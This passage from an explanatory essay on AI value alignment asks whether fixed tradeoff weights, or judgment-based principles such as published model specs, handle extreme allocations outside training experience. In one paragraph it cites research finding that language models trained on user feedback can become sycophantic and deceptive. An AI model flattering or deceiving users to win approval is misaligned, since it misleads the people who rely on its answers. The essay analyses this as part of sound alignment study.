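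People can judge some extreme allocations without estimating a tradeoff rate. For example, they can say whether a world without drinking water would be worse than this one. An optimizer could treat these judgments as limits it must not cross. This would rule out the worst allocations, but the rates between the status quo and those limits would still be unknown.

### Systems without fixed weights

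The proposals so far mostly assume that a system maximizes an explicit score. A critic could object that the leading AI developers don't build their assistants this way. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models set out principles that the models learn to apply with judgment. These principles are not a table of weights, so on this view the argument against fitted weights applies only to a design that nobody uses.

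The objection is too broad, because government agencies still multiply amounts by fixed values and designers of self-driving cars have published reward functions that are weighted sums. It is stronger against claims about AI assistants. A model that uses judgment can recognize that a request would lead to an unusual outcome and stop to ask, which a weighted sum gives an optimizer no reason to do.

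But developers still use scores to train these models. Neth cites 2025 work by Williams and colleagues as evidence that language models trained on user feedback can become sycophantic and deceptive because users like the results. A model's choices can also imply tradeoff rates that nobody wrote down, as the hotel experiment showed.

A more basic reply is that a model also learns its judgment from familiar cases. Two models could apply "minimize harm" identically in every training conversation and still disagree about the extreme allocation (100, 0), just as two value functions can have the same tradeoff rate at the status quo but differ at that extreme. Written principles help only if the model learns the reasons behind them and applies those reasons in new situations.

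Two of the 2026 studies described earlier give some reason for doubt. In *Rubric Dropout*, training against written criteria for good answers did the most damage on material unlike the training data. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that a model's preferences between countries change with its deployment context. This is only indirect evidence, because criteria for answering medical and science questions are much narrower than general principles. A model that had learned the reasons behind its principles might also do better.

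A model might still handle an allocation far outside human experience well if it recognizes that the allocation is unfamiliar and asks people before going further. Those people would face the same kind of hypothetical question that Reddy and colleagues put to their simulated users, but unlike the simulated users, they would have no correct label to give.
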